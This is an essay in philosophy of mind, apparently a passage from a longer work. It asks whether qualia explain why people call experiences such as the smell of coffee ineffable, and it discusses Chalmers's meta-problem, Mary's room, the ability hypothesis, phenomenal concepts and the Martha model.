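Other philosophers agree that people detect colours and smells but think that these belong to objects outside the head. Skokowski (2022) argues in *Sensing Qualia* that the senses are physical detectors whose biological function is to detect properties of the world. He says that "Lucy", a human ancestor who lived 3.2 million years ago, would have benefited from sensing whether a plum was ripe, but he sees no comparable benefit in wholly internal qualities. He also cites the philosopher G. E. Moore, who observed that people who try to introspect the sensation of blue find only the blue. Alex Byrne likewise denies, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, that experiences have the "mental qualities" that David Rosenthal attributes to them.

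If these philosophers are right, there is no inner quale between the brain state and the words, and a person who says "I can't describe it" is talking about the coffee. A lack of vocabulary or practice could explain why they have so little to say about it, and the studies of smell among the Jahai and their neighbours suggest that both matter.

The arguments for looking outside the head are not conclusive. Moore's observation leaves open where the blue is. Skokowski follows Dretske in pointing out that nobody who looks inside a brain will find a shade of yellow, but Pessoa wouldn't expect anyone to. Allsop's device shows that how a strawberry looks depends on what happens after light reaches the retina, but this doesn't prove that redness is in the brain. A philosopher who puts colours on the surfaces of things can say that the device makes the brain misrepresent a red strawberry as green.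 Psilocybin visions are harder to explain in this way, since there may be nothing outside the person that has the qualities they describe. Skokowski limits his theory to the qualia of the senses.

### A reason why description fails

The bare pure-qualia account doesn't explain what makes qualia ineffable. T. R. Le tries to explain this in *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness*, starting from the premise that no quantity can capture a quale. Scientists can measure what causes the taste of an apple and how similar it is to the taste of a pear, but not what it is like in itself. In a complete mathematical model of the brain, zero would be the wrong value for the taste, because the taste is not nothing, and any other value would fail to capture it. Le conjectures that the model would contain a singularity where the taste occurs, a place where the mathematics requires a quantity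 but none exists. More exactly, if R(x) is the set of values that meet some requirement when a system is in state x, the state is singular when R(x) is empty.

Le illustrates this with dice that beat one another in a circle. Suppose that die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. On average A beats B in five throws out of nine, B beats C in five out of nine, and C beats A in five out of nine. A device has to give each die a rating, so that whichever of two dice wins more often has the higher one. The ratings must satisfy

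A > B, B > C and C > A

and no three numbers do, so R(x) is empty. More information about the dice wouldn't help. According to Le, a system has experience exactly when its own attempt to determine a quantity fails in this way, and in human brains the failures probably involve similar circles of comparisons.

A scientist could then find the exact point at which quantification fails in someone who bites into an apple. If the theory is right, this would show that the person was having an experience. It still wouldn't tell the scientist how the apple tasted, and the scientist would have to taste it to find out. Le calls ineffability "the horizon seen from outside". Unlike the bare account, this theory gives scientists a physical sign of qualia to look for and a reason why their measurements would stop at a particular place.

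However, the theory explains less about ineffability than it seems to. Le assumes that qualia can't be quantified and doesn't derive this from anything more basic. It would also take a further argument to show that words can't describe what numbers can't, because most descriptions don't use numbers. Someone who says that coffee smells burnt and slightly sweet, for example, hasn't quantified anything. It is also unclear whether brains contain the right kind of circle. People can see a plain blue wall even though it gives the visual system no contradiction to reconcile, and Le regards this as the main open challenge for the part of the theory that concerns circles.

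The link to what people say is weaker still. Le holds that a person's reports depend on the circuits in which quantification fails, but doesn't explain how such a failure leads anyone to say "I can't describe it". One of the paper's tests could be adapted to check whether it does. Suppose surgeons could repair every such failure in a patient's brain while preserving the ability to tell blue from green. The theory implies that the patient would no longer experience anything. If the patient still said that blue was impossible to describe, the failures had not been the reason for saying it.

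### What the bare account predicts

Without additions like Le's, the pure-qualia account makes fairly definite predictions about who should call which experiences ineffable, and when.

If this account is right, anyone with qualia, a working detector and a language should make these reports. Vocabulary and culture shouldn't matter much, because they don't change the nature of qualia. The Jahai's skill at naming smells doesn't refute this, because people can name a smell without conveying what it is like. A fairer test would be to ask Jahai and Dutch speakers whether their words would tell someone with no sense of smell what petrol smells like. The account predicts that both groups would say no equally often.

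If qualia explain the reports, people should also call an experience ineffable whenever they attend to it and try to describe it, whether it is their first cup of coffee or their thousandth. Training might give a perfumer better words, but it shouldn't reduce the feeling that the words leave something out. Intensity shouldn't matter either, since a faint itch has a quale just as a vision does. The account therefore doesn't predict the high ineffability scores after psilocybin. A defender could suggest that the drug makes people attend more closely to their qualia. Researchers could check this by testing whether people on the drug also find the colour of a carpet unusually hard to describe.

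Finally, on the pure-qualia account, people should say that they can't describe experiences of any kind, and they shouldn't say similar things where no quale is involved. Yet cyclists often can't explain how they keep their balance. The post on Conscious Entities compares knowledge of qualia to knowing how to ride a bike, because neither can be passed on in words. The comparison is apt, but it is awkward for the pure-qualia account. Riding a bike may well have a distinctive feel, but what the cyclist can't put into words is a skill. So at least sometimes, people can't describe something for reasons that have nothing to do with qualia.

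Qualia would explain reports of experiences that seem unteachable or simple better than reports of experiences that are overwhelming or too detailed for words. Someone with indescribable qualia could still remember exact shades perfectly, or have plenty to say about a newborn child.

A defender of the qualia explanation can reply that qualia are always ineffable, and that vocabulary, practice, memory and strong emotion only affect how often people notice and mention this. But those factors would then explain all the known differences in who makes the reports and when, and the defender would still have to find something about the reports that only qualia could explain.

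## Does the appeal to qualia assume what it should explain?

Even if everyone called their experiences ineffable equally often, critics could object that the pure-qualia account assumes what it should explain. This objection can mean three things. The account may be circular, if it defines qualia as ineffable and then uses them to explain ineffability. It may be empty, if "ineffable by nature" only restates that people can't describe their experiences. Or it may be incomplete, because it doesn't explain how a quale leads to a spoken sentence.

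### Circular, empty or incomplete

Whether the appeal to qualia is circular depends on what "qualia" means. Dennett lists ineffability among the defining properties of qualia. In that sense of the word, saying that experiences are ineffable because they have qualia only means that they are ineffable because they have ineffable properties. But the pure-qualia account is meant to explain why people *call* their experiences ineffable, and it isn't circular to explain a statement by the fact it states. A defender can also use the broad definition, which doesn't include ineffability, and argue separately that nobody can describe qualia.

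The explanation may still be circular in a subtler way. If the only evidence that qualia are ineffable is that people say they can't describe them, the reports support the claim and the claim explains the reports. This is a less serious problem than it sounds. Footprints in the snow may be the only evidence that someone crossed the garden, and the crossing still explains them. It explains them well because we know how feet make prints, and because a walker would account for details that a falling branch would not, such as the even spacing of the prints.

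The standard example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*. Examiners ask a medical student why opium puts people to sleep, and he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. His answer is true, and it even rules out the possibility that the patient's trust in the doctor causes the sleep. But it gives no hint of how opium works or what else to expect from it. Chemists later isolated morphine from opium, and pharmacologists found the brain receptors it acts on. Doctors can now explain why related drugs also make people sleepy and why another drug reverses the effect.

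"Qualia are ineffable by nature" resembles the student's answer that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. It attributes to the smell of coffee a power to resist description, and the only evidence for this power is that descriptions fail. The phrase "by nature" adds no explanation. Qualia themselves are less open to this objection, because people claim to know them directly, by smelling coffee or having a headache, whereas the student knew of the dormitive virtue only from sleepy patients. Rival explanations are more informative. In *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?*, for example, Dennett attributes the ineffability to the low resolution of the brain's access to its own states, and he adds that wine enthusiasts can improve theirs with training.

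The charge of incompleteness is the most serious, because it would stand even if qualia exist and really are ineffable.

### From the quale to the words

For the person with the jar of coffee, the explanation runs as follows:

1. The smell, as the person experiences it, is a quale.
2. No possible description could capture that quale.
3. Something in the person's brain detects the quale.
4. Therefore, the person says "I can't describe it".

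The conclusion doesn't follow. The three premises could all be true of someone who drinks the coffee while reading a newspaper and never mentions it, or of someone whose only comment is "Lovely". To reach the conclusion, a defender has to add at least four more steps:

- the person tries to describe the smell;
- the attempt fails by the person's own standards;
- the person notices the failure;
- the person blames the smell, and not a poor vocabulary or a bad night's sleep.

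None of these steps mentions qualia, and each needs explaining. For example, whether an attempt fails depends on what the speaker is trying to do. The Jahai speakers in the smell experiments mostly gave a short word and stopped. That word may have captured no more of the quale than the Dutch participants' long descriptions did, but the Jahai speakers had done what they set out to do, so they had no failure to notice.

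People also differ in what they conclude when they fail to describe an experience. In a commentary on Chalmers's paper about the meta-problem, Irvine distinguishes having an intuition about consciousness from giving it weight in one's reasoning. The same distinction presumably applies to failed descriptions. One person who can't describe a smell thinks no more about it, while another concludes that smells are beyond language. Both have qualia, so the mere presence of qualia can't explain the difference.

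Cyclists who can't explain how they balance rarely call balancing ineffable. They are more likely to say "I don't know how I do it" or "You just get the feel of it". A defender of qualia may say this is because the smell of coffee has a quale and the skill of balancing does not. But a headache has a quale too, and most people with a headache don't say that words fail them. The more important difference seems to be that cyclists don't think they know how they balance, and assume a physicist could tell them, whereas coffee drinkers feel that they know exactly what the coffee smells like but still can't say it. The numbered premises don't explain how people come to feel this way.

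Another difficulty is that premise 2 covers every possible description, while someone sniffing a jar of coffee tries perhaps three or four words. Suppose a perfect description of the smell exists, but in a vocabulary that nobody will invent for a thousand years. The person would still try the same few words, fail and say the same thing. Similarly, someone who fails to undo a tight knot may announce that nobody could undo it, just as they would if the ends of the rope were joined so that the knot really couldn't be undone. The impossibility would explain why nobody ever succeeds, however long they pull. In the same way, ineffable qualia might explain why no speaker of any language can teach a blind person what red looks like, but they don't explain one remark about one jar of coffee any better than a shortage of words does.

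Suppose a camera is wired to a sign that displays "red" whenever something red comes into view. The camera explains why the sign displays "red", but describing the camera in more detail wouldn't explain why a sign would display "red is indescribable". Even if red is indescribable, nothing in the camera responds to that fact, so the sign would work the same way if red could be described. To make the sign display "red is indescribable", an engineer would have to add something, such as a table of descriptions. The device might then display "between red and blue" for purple, because that is purple's entry in the table, and "indescribable" for red, because red's entry is blank. It would display "indescribable" for any colour without an entry, however easily someone else could describe that colour.

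Even if the brain could detect ineffability itself, this wouldn't explain why the same person calls one smell indescribable and finds plenty to say about another. On the pure-qualia account, every quale is always ineffable, so such a detector might distinguish experiences from beliefs, but it would give the same reading for every experience.

Some philosophers appeal to acquaintance instead of a detector. According to Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, some of them hold that being acquainted with an experience is like knowing a thing, not like knowing that something is the case. This would presumably explain why it is hard to explain red to someone who has never seen it, because there would be no proposition to pass on. But "nobody can put this into words" is a proposition, so these philosophers still have to explain how people get from the experience to that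 claim.

*Can we talk about this?* (Conscious Entities, 2018) maintains that qualia have no effects. If that is right, qualia cannot cause people to call their experiences ineffable.

### "Because it is, and they can see it"

A defender of qualia can reply that nobody makes these demands of other explanations. People call grass green because it is green and they can see that it is. Nobody calls that explanation circular, although it takes the greenness of grass for granted, and nobody asks for a diagram of the visual system before accepting it. The defender could likewise say that people call their experiences ineffable because they are ineffable and people notice.

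This works well against the charge of circularity, because when someone says something true about what is in front of them, its truth is normally part of the reason they say it. It is a weaker answer to the charge of incompleteness. People accept the short explanation about grass because they know, or could look up, roughly how to fill it in. *A Role for Qualia* gives the outline for seeing another person: light reflects off them and enters the eye, the retina and optic nerve process it, and signals travel to the visual cortex. The paper then raises the question of why the firing of those neurons should be an experience of seeing someone, and not of hearing middle C. That is a form of the hard problem, which nobody has solved. But scientists can explain why people call grass green and tomatoes red without solving it, because light from the two affects the eye and the brain differently. The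 pure-qualia account relies entirely on the unexplained part to explain why people call their experiences ineffable.

It is also much easier to check whether grass is green than whether a smell is ineffable. Other people will correct someone who calls grass red, and an instrument can measure the light the grass reflects. Only a good description could show that someone was wrong to call a smell ineffable, and that person can always say that the description leaves something out.

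Even the greenness of grass is a disputed example. Chalmers discusses a "meta-problem of colour", which is to explain why colours seem to be special qualities of objects, beyond their physical properties. A common view is that objects have no such qualities, and that the visual system represents them as if they did because this is an efficient way to keep track of which objects are alike. If so, people say that grass is green because of how its surface reflects light and how their visual systems classify surfaces, not because grass has the special quality they seem to see. A critic of qualia can suggest that ineffability is a similar case.

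Believers in qualia can reply that, as Chalmers notes, people find it fairly easy to accept that colours are not really on the surfaces of things, but much harder to accept that their own experiences are not real. This is a reason to think that experiences exist, but only a weak reason to think that they are ineffable, since someone struggling to describe a wine may readily accept that "gooseberries" was the word they wanted.

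### Explanations that leave out experience

In setting out the meta-problem, Chalmers considers an explanation much like the pure-qualia account, namely that people judge consciousness to be a problem because they notice problematic features it really has. He allows that this might be a reasonable explanation in some contexts. But it is not neutral between those who believe in consciousness and those who think it is an illusion. It could also turn an easy problem back into a hard one, because nobody could fully explain the judgements without first explaining consciousness.

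He therefore asks for a topic-neutral explanation, roughly one that doesn't mention consciousness, qualia, awareness or anything similar. It might describe mechanisms in the brain, or the way a mind represents its own states. Ideally it would also include some history, such as what use, if any, these judgements were to our ancestors. If no topic-neutral explanation is possible, he wants to know why not.

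The pure-qualia account doesn't meet this requirement, since it mentions qualia, but that doesn't make it false. Chalmers says that believers in consciousness may want to relax the requirement for some purposes. He also points out that a topic-neutral explanation can be correct even if experience affects what people do. Descartes thought that a non-physical mind acts on the brain through the pineal gland. If such a mind worked by carrying out a definite computation, someone could explain human behaviour by describing the computation, without ever mentioning that a conscious mind performs it. Similarly, a psychologist can describe the steps by which people add two numbers without mentioning neurons, although neurons do the adding. (Some illusionists argue that a topic-neutral explanation would nevertheless leave people with no good reason to believe in consciousness.)

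The remark about easy and hard problems doesn't settle the matter by itself, because good explanations often rest on something that nobody has explained yet. Newton explained the tides by gravity and admitted that he didn't know what caused gravity. But he had a law that gave the strength of the pull at any distance, and he could use it to explain why the highest tides come near the new and full moon. Defenders of the pure-qualia account have no comparable law connecting qualia with speech.

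Ineffability reports are easier to describe neutrally, without mentioning consciousness, than most of the judgements that interest Chalmers. He has to replace "consciousness is non-physical" with something like "we have special properties that are non-physical". The Dutch participant who couldn't say exactly what a smell was did not mention consciousness, so that report needs no such rewording.

In *Disillusioned*, Balog argues that no topic-neutral explanation could be complete. Suppose someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones says, when a friend brings a red one, "I don't want this carnation in my house." The sentence doesn't mention colour, but an explanation that left out colour would wrongly predict that the person would turn away a pink carnation too. Balog thinks that explanations that leave out consciousness similarly predict that people will be puzzled by states that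 don't puzzle them.

Balog imagines yogis who can pick out certain states of their own brains directly, just by being in them. These states have no felt quality, and the yogis admit they have no idea what the states are. Described in topic-neutral terms, their concepts of these states are almost exactly like our concepts of experiences. Yet the yogis arguably wouldn't find the states especially mysterious. Balog concludes that our puzzlement about experience depends on our acquaintance with it, which topic-neutral terms can't capture.

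This argument is weaker for ineffability than for the sense of mystery. A yogi asked to describe one of these states would presumably have to say something like "I can't, I just know when I'm in it". That is very close to an ineffability report, but about a state with no quale. The yogis also say they have no idea what their states are, whereas people who smell coffee think they know perfectly well what the smell is like, and this difference could be included in a neutral explanation.

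Balog and Chalmers both discuss beliefs as another contrast, because people know directly what they believe but find their beliefs much less puzzling than experience. That difference is hard to explain neutrally, but it is easy to explain why nobody calls the belief that Paris is in France ineffable. Anyone who has that belief can express it by saying "Paris is in France".

### A challenge for theories of consciousness

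Chalmers believes in consciousness, and he challenges others who do. If some mechanism is the basis of consciousness, it should play a central role in causing people's judgements about consciousness. He thinks it would be extremely strange if whatever makes people conscious had little to do with their saying that they are. In 1990 he had proposed a similar test, which requires a complete theory of mind to explain both why people are conscious and why they claim to be, with explanations that fit together.

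Several well-known theories of consciousness have trouble explaining why people describe their experiences as they do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is based on the integration of information within a system. The theory also implies that any highly integrated system could have a simulated counterpart with no integration that would behave identically and say the same things. Integration therefore seems inessential to what people say about their experiences. Global workspace theory does rather better. On this theory, information becomes conscious when a "workspace" makes it available to many other systems in the brain. People can probably report only what is widely available in this way, so the workspace has some connection with reports. But it is less clear why the workspace would lead anyone to say that consciousness is puzzling or that a smell is beyond words.

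The pure-qualia account does worse because it offers no mechanism to examine. For ineffability, a version of the 1990 test would require a theory to explain why experiences are ineffable, why people say so, and how the two explanations fit together. A defender of the account can say that qualia are ineffable by nature and that people detect them. But detecting something doesn't lead to calling it indescribable, as the sign that displays "red" illustrates.

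Chalmers himself doesn't expect consciousness alone to explain the judgements. He thinks it plausible that some further introspective process is needed to turn an experience into a judgement about it. A defender of qualia could accept this and look for the process, but then much of the explanation for why people call their experiences ineffable would lie in that process, not simply in their having qualia. Other writers have tried to describe such a process without assuming qualia, as Alexander does for talk about the redness of red in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*.

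Explanations that don't rely on bare qualia can be incomplete too. Chalmers admits that his own favourite proposal is in some respects "closer to a fleshed-out explanandum", a fuller statement of what needs explaining. But it divides the problem into parts that psychologists can study separately, such as why people seem to know their own experiences immediately.

### Can the reports show who is right?

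The meta-problem paper drew 39 commentaries (Chalmers 2020, *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?*). In one of them, *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, Papineau (2019) complained that the paper had pushed aside the most popular position. He said that most philosophers of mind are materialists who believe that conscious states exist and are physical. Chalmers cites a survey in which 56% of professional philosophers endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% endorsed non-physicalism. On this materialist view, people do feel pain, but they are wrong to think that it is something more than what happens in the brain. Researchers would still need experiments to find out why people find this mistake so compelling.

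A materialist can treat ineffability in much the same way. The smell of coffee is real, the belief that no words could describe it may be true or false, and why people hold that belief is a question for psychology.

Papineau has another argument that carries over to ineffability. Philosophers often trace the puzzle of consciousness to the fact that nobody can deduce what an experience is like from physical facts by reasoning alone. Papineau accepts this fact but doubts that it explains why ordinary people are puzzled. Many other kinds of facts also seem impossible to deduce this way, yet they don't puzzle anyone. Some philosophers say the obstacle is deeper for consciousness, but others disagree, and if the experts can't settle the matter, ordinary people are unlikely to be responding to it. Whether every possible description of a smell must fail is an equally abstruse question, so it would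 be surprising if people who call the smell of coffee indescribable were responding to the answer.

White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, doubts that explaining what people say will show who is right about consciousness. He distinguishes dualists, who think consciousness exists and is not physical, from reductive realists such as Papineau, who think it exists and is physical, and eliminativists, who think it doesn't exist. All three can accept that the brain has a model of its own states and that people's statements about consciousness come from this model. The dualist can add that experiences accompany the states or help produce the statements. The reductive realist can identify experience with part of this mechanism, and the eliminativist can say that the model represents something that doesn't exist. White argues that nobody can tell which explanation is correct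 for a particular person without first taking a position on what consciousness is.

Attempts to break the tie tend to beg the question. Chalmers rejects eliminativism because he thinks people obviously feel pain. An eliminativist can deny that they do and explain why it seems obvious. Chalmers answers that the existence of pain is more obvious than any philosophical theory. White sympathises with him but thinks the argument ends in stalemate.

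People can be certain that they have qualia, such as pain, without having any view about whether qualia are ineffable. White suggests that people can pick out an experience by attending to it and thinking "*that* smell", which leaves open whether anyone could describe it. Chalmers also says that the hard problem would be just as hard if consciousness were not ineffable.

White's argument gives believers in qualia a partial defense. If a rival theory can also explain the reports, we can't tell from the reports alone whether qualia have anything to do with them. A dualist can even concede that some reports have purely physical causes, whereas an eliminativist must insist that experience never produces any. But White does think we can rule out a position with no workable account of how people come to say what they say. The bare pure-qualia account fails by that standard, but a dualist can meet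 it by adding the missing steps.

The stalemate over what consciousness is need not extend to why people say they can't describe something. Researchers could teach Dutch speakers a dozen smell words like those of the Jahai, have them practise for a year, and count how often they still couldn't describe a smell. If that happened much less often than before, dualists, materialists and eliminativists could all agree that the speakers had mainly lacked words and practice.

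## Why can't a description give someone an experience they have never had?

Learning Jahai smell words might help Dutch speakers describe the petrol and smoke they have smelled all their lives, but it would do little to teach someone born without a sense of smell what those things smell like. Similarly, no lesson seems able to teach a person born blind what red looks like. Qualia have their best chance of explaining this kind of ineffability, because a bigger vocabulary wouldn't remove it.

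Philosophers discussed the problem long before Jackson introduced Mary. *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes C. D. Broad's imagined archangel, who knows all the physical truths but not the peculiar smell of ammonia. A physicalist could insist that the archangel would know the smell. Mary is a better example, according to the article, because she leaves her room. Anyone who says she already knew what red looks like has to explain why she seems to learn it when she leaves.

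### A fact outside physics

In 1982, Jackson argued that Mary learns a fact that her textbooks didn't contain because it isn't physical. In *Mind and Illusion*, he later described her story as a vivid way of claiming that physical information isn't enough to deduce what colour experiences are like. Chalmers still thinks she lacks a fact. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, he treats this as part of "phenomenal realism", the view of experience he defends.

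If Mary lacks a non-physical fact, it is clear why physics lessons don't help her, but less clear why no other lesson would. A non-physical fact can still be easy to state. If there are ghosts, for example, someone who has met one can tell a friend about it. If Mary's missing fact were like that, her colleagues outside the room, who know what red looks like, could tell her over the telephone. David Lewis (1988) pointed out in *What Experience Teaches* that lessons in a non-physical science would be as useless to her as lessons in physics. So a defender of qualia has to add that this particular fact can't be put into words, which is what needed explaining.

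### Abilities that lessons don't impart

Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities and no new information. On this view, called the ability hypothesis, knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Lewis credited the idea to Laurence Nemirow's 1979 dissertation. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983) gives the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. People who have tasted it can imagine the taste and so predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lessons don't give anyone this ability, but that is no more surprising than failing to learn to swim from a lecture.

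Lewis described a machine to show how something could have all the information and still lack an ability. One part of the machine stores what people tell it and answers questions by reasoning from that information. The other part recognises patterns by making a template of a pattern it is shown and comparing later patterns with the template. Suppose the first part stores the position of every dot in a pattern that the machine has never been shown. The machine can answer any question about the dots, but it can't recognise the pattern on sight, because it has no template and can't make one from a description. Once it is shown the pattern, it can recognise it, though it has gained no new information about the dots. Lewis suggested that people might be rather like this machine.

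If Lewis was right, descriptions fail because of how people happen to be built. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, notes that Lewis thought magic or future neuroscience could give someone the abilities without the experience. Dennett imagined a similar case, "Swamp Mary", which Mandik discusses in *The Neurophilosophy of Subjectivity*. Just before Mary's release, lightning happens to put her brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have produced. When she does see one, she reacts as if she had already seen many.

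Several critics deny that abilities are what Mary gains. Earl Conee imagined a Mary who can't visualise anything. While looking at her first tomato, she seems to know what red looks like, even though she can't imagine it. Nemirow replied that Conee may have taken away that knowledge along with her imagination. Cath describes a compromise in which people know what an experience is like by noticing it while it lasts and by having the abilities afterwards.

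A more serious objection is that Mary seems to learn the answer to a question. She might say, "I always wondered what it was like to see red, and now I know." Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, argue that neither a new ability nor acquaintance with red would by itself be an appropriate answer. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, responds that almost everyone who writes about the hypothesis wrongly takes it to exclude all factual knowledge. Lewis denied only that seeing red lets Mary rule out possibilities she couldn't rule out before. She could therefore come to think "Red looks like this" without learning anything about the world that her textbooks had left undecided.

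*Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts* calls the hypothesis "simply perverse" because it reduces knowing what an experience is like to the effects of knowing it. This objection is weaker when the hypothesis is used to explain why people call their experiences ineffable, since those reports are themselves effects. If people can't pass on abilities in words, they can't convey the taste of Vegemite to someone who has never had it, whatever the taste is in itself. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why people feel they know exactly what Vegemite tastes like, when cyclists don't feel they know how they balance.

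### Learning about war from a book

Books can teach people something about experiences they have never had. Cath discusses *What It Is Like to Go to War*, which the Vietnam veteran Karl Marlantes wrote partly for young people thinking of enlisting and for the politicians who might send them to war. Some readers will learn only facts from it, such as that soldiers can feel elated in combat. Cath calls this "bronze" knowledge. An ambulance officer who has treated people in shock can do better by using memories of that work to imagine a battlefield. Cath calls this "silver" knowledge and reserves "gold" for people who have been to war.

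Mary could do something similar with shapes and shades of grey. Mandik doubts many philosophers would expect her first 17-sided polygon or a new shade of grey to surprise her, because she has seen other polygons and greys. Red is different because nothing in her room resembles it closely enough. Cath thinks there may be simple experiences like this that nobody can imagine without having had them, but he leaves open whether any experience is really that simple.

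On the pure-qualia account, every quale is equally ineffable, which makes it hard to explain why some experiences are easier to teach than others. A defender can reply that Marlantes doesn't put any qualia into words. The ambulance officer already knows the fear and the sight of blood, and Marlantes only describes how to combine them. This is a good reply, but it means that what a listener can learn depends on which experiences they have already had, which the ability hypothesis also predicts.

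### Concepts that come from having the experience

When Mary says "Now I know", she seems to express a thought she couldn't have had in her room. Many physicalists agree that the thought is new but deny that it is about a new fact. They say that Mary has acquired a phenomenal concept, a concept that people apply to their own experiences through introspection. People who lack the concept of dark matter can't have beliefs about dark matter. In the same way, on this view, people who lack the phenomenal concept of seeing red can't think "So *this* is what red looks like."

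Most philosophers who believe in phenomenal concepts hold that a person must have an experience to form a phenomenal concept of it, but they disagree about why. Brian Loar thought these concepts let a person recognise an experience and refer to it directly, without a description. Papineau and Balog have compared them to quotation marks. A writer can refer to a word by putting it between quotation marks, and a person can likewise think about an experience by using that experience, or an imagined version of it, as part of the thought. Someone who has never had the experience has nothing to use in this way. Papineau later revised his account but maintained that it still answers the standard arguments for dualism.

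Loar's recognitional version has trouble explaining what Mary thinks when she sees her first tomato. Peter Carruthers, in *Reducing the Phenomenal*, explains that he used to think of phenomenal concepts as recognitional but changed his mind because people can only recognise what they have experienced before. Mary thinks "So this is what it is like to see colour" the first time she sees it. The comparison with quotation avoids this difficulty because she can use the new experience itself to form the thought.

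Michael Tye gives an example of how two concepts can refer to the same thing. Suppose that seeing red is a certain brain state, and that Mary, still in her room, watches that state on a scanner while someone outside looks at a tomato. She can point at the screen and correctly think "*That* is what it is like to see red", but intuitively she still doesn't know what it is like. She has a concept that refers to the right state, but she didn't get that concept by being in the state herself.

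This also explains why a description can't supply the missing concept. A parent can teach a child what a unicorn is because the child already has the concepts of a horse and a horn. If the phenomenal concept of red isn't made of other concepts, the parent has nothing to build it from. Sighted people can apply the concept effortlessly, so they will feel that they know something definite, which the ability hypothesis left unexplained. None of this requires anything non-physical. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet observe that however much physical information people have, they can always think that it might all be true without this feeling being present. Physicalists attribute this to the concepts involved, not to the feeling.

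Mandik doubts that the concept depends on the experience. Forming a concept presumably means changing some connections in the brain, and he asks why signals from higher brain areas couldn't make the same changes as signals from the eyes. He calls the claim that they can't a "bold empirical conjecture". He supports his doubt with afterimages predicted by the philosopher Paul Churchland, which arise when some of the cells that process colour are tired and others are not. They include an orange more intensely orange than any surface and a yellow as dark as black, although Wittgenstein had once asked why there is no blackish yellow.

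Mandik compares two people who have seen all the ordinary colours but none of these afterimages. Larry knows nothing about the theory, while "Hyperbolic Mary" knows all of it. Mary will be less surprised than Larry when she first sees pitch-dark yellow, so Mandik concludes that she already knew more than he did about what it would be like.

However, people can be less surprised by something just because they expected it. Hyperbolic Mary has also seen yellow and black, so she is more like the ambulance officer than like someone born blind. These afterimages are fairly easy to produce, so researchers could run a version of this comparison. They could teach the theory to half of a group of volunteers, show everyone several unfamiliar afterimages, and ask which one was pitch-dark yellow. If the volunteers who had learned the theory did no better than the others, Mandik's argument would be much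 weaker. Even if they did much better, it would be unclear whether a description could teach someone who had never seen a colour what one looks like.

### Are these concepts too thin?

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers says physicalists hope to use phenomenal concepts to explain in physical terms why consciousness seems inexplicable, even if they can't explain consciousness itself that way. He thinks this plan fails. For any account a physicalist gives of phenomenal concepts, he asks whether a zombie would have the concepts it describes.

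If a zombie could lack phenomenal concepts, the physical facts don't guarantee that anyone has them. Physics then can't fully explain these concepts, and the physicalist has replaced one explanatory gap with another. If a zombie would have to have them, physics may be able to explain them, but they are not enough to explain what Mary learns when she first sees red. Her zombie twin would form the same concepts on leaving the room without finding out what red looks like, because nothing looks like anything to a zombie.

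Physicalists have answered both parts of the argument. For example, Murillo-Lara (2023) argues in *Leaving the Dream Behind* that the second part is mistaken about why zombies can't be in our position with regard to consciousness.

Chalmers's argument is about what people know, and it is a weaker objection to phenomenal concepts as an explanation of what people say. If thin concepts are enough to make zombie Mary say that no one could have told her what red was like, they could be enough to make Mary say it too. But they may not explain why people find their experiences so mysterious, which was Balog's point about the yogis.

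### Martha's missing connection

Phenomenal concepts might explain what Mary is thinking when she calls red indescribable, but not which mechanisms make her say it. *Seeing Red* (2011), by the LessWrong writer orthonormal, began a series of posts that tries to explain those mechanisms with a simple model. It starts with which events people find ineffable. If Mary counted past 100 for the first time and got to 113 sheep, nobody would expect her to marvel at what 113 looks like. Nor would she marvel at how her first pineapple felt in her small intestine, though she might marvel at its taste. Counting is almost entirely conscious and digestion almost entirely unconscious, whereas the experiences that seem ineffable are those people are conscious of but mostly process unconsciously.

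The model is an imaginary creature called Martha, whose mind is a graph, a network of nodes joined by connections of varying strength. The nodes correspond to things like objects, memories and actions. Active nodes affect their neighbours and can change the connections, and sometimes one new connection rearranges much of the network. Martha can talk only about what orthonormal calls the conscious subgraph, the small part of the graph connected to her language centres. Her species evolved this way because it is useful to tell others that a food tastes good but rarely useful to tell them how it is being digested.

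Martha also has a mechanism that detects when she has learned something. Suppose she hears a story in which the villain turns out to be the hero's father. Two nodes in her conscious subgraph merge, which leads to other changes. For example, she concludes that the hero's old teacher must have lied, and that the hero killing the villain would no longer be a happy ending. The mechanism detects these changes, traces them to their source and produces the thought "I just learned that the villain is his father."

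Now suppose that Martha has never seen colours but has studied them as thoroughly as Mary. She knows that apples are red and which colours lie between which others, and her conscious subgraph includes a good model of her whole mind. Then she sees a red apple:

1. Unconscious parts of her visual system form a great many new connections.
2. These pull on the conscious nodes for colours and coloured objects and rearrange them.
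3. The learning mechanism notices the rearrangement and searches the conscious subgraph for the new connection that started it.
4. It doesn't find one. The connection between "apple" and "red" was already there, and the new connections are outside the area it searches.
5. Martha says that she has learned something about colours but can't say what.

Studying couldn't have prevented this, because when Martha learned about her visual system, she added connections to her conscious model of it, not to the visual system itself. In the same way, drawing a bridge on a map of California doesn't build a bridge. She could even have predicted that she would be lost for words.

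The Martha model fills in some steps that the pure-qualia account leaves out. Martha's mind searches for something to say and finds nothing, and she blames the colours because the upheaval involved them. A programmer could build every part of the model. But orthonormal gave Martha a learning mechanism that searches only the conscious part of her mind, and there is no evidence that people have one like it. It is also unclear why she couldn't say "I learned what red looks like", as Mary does.

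The model works best for first experiences. Someone drinking their thousandth cup of coffee learns little from it, yet may still call the smell indescribable. For familiar experiences, orthonormal suggests a similar mechanism that traces what activated the conscious nodes rather than what rearranged them. It would also yield nothing to report, but this part of the model is only a sketch.

### Labels that only work inside one mind

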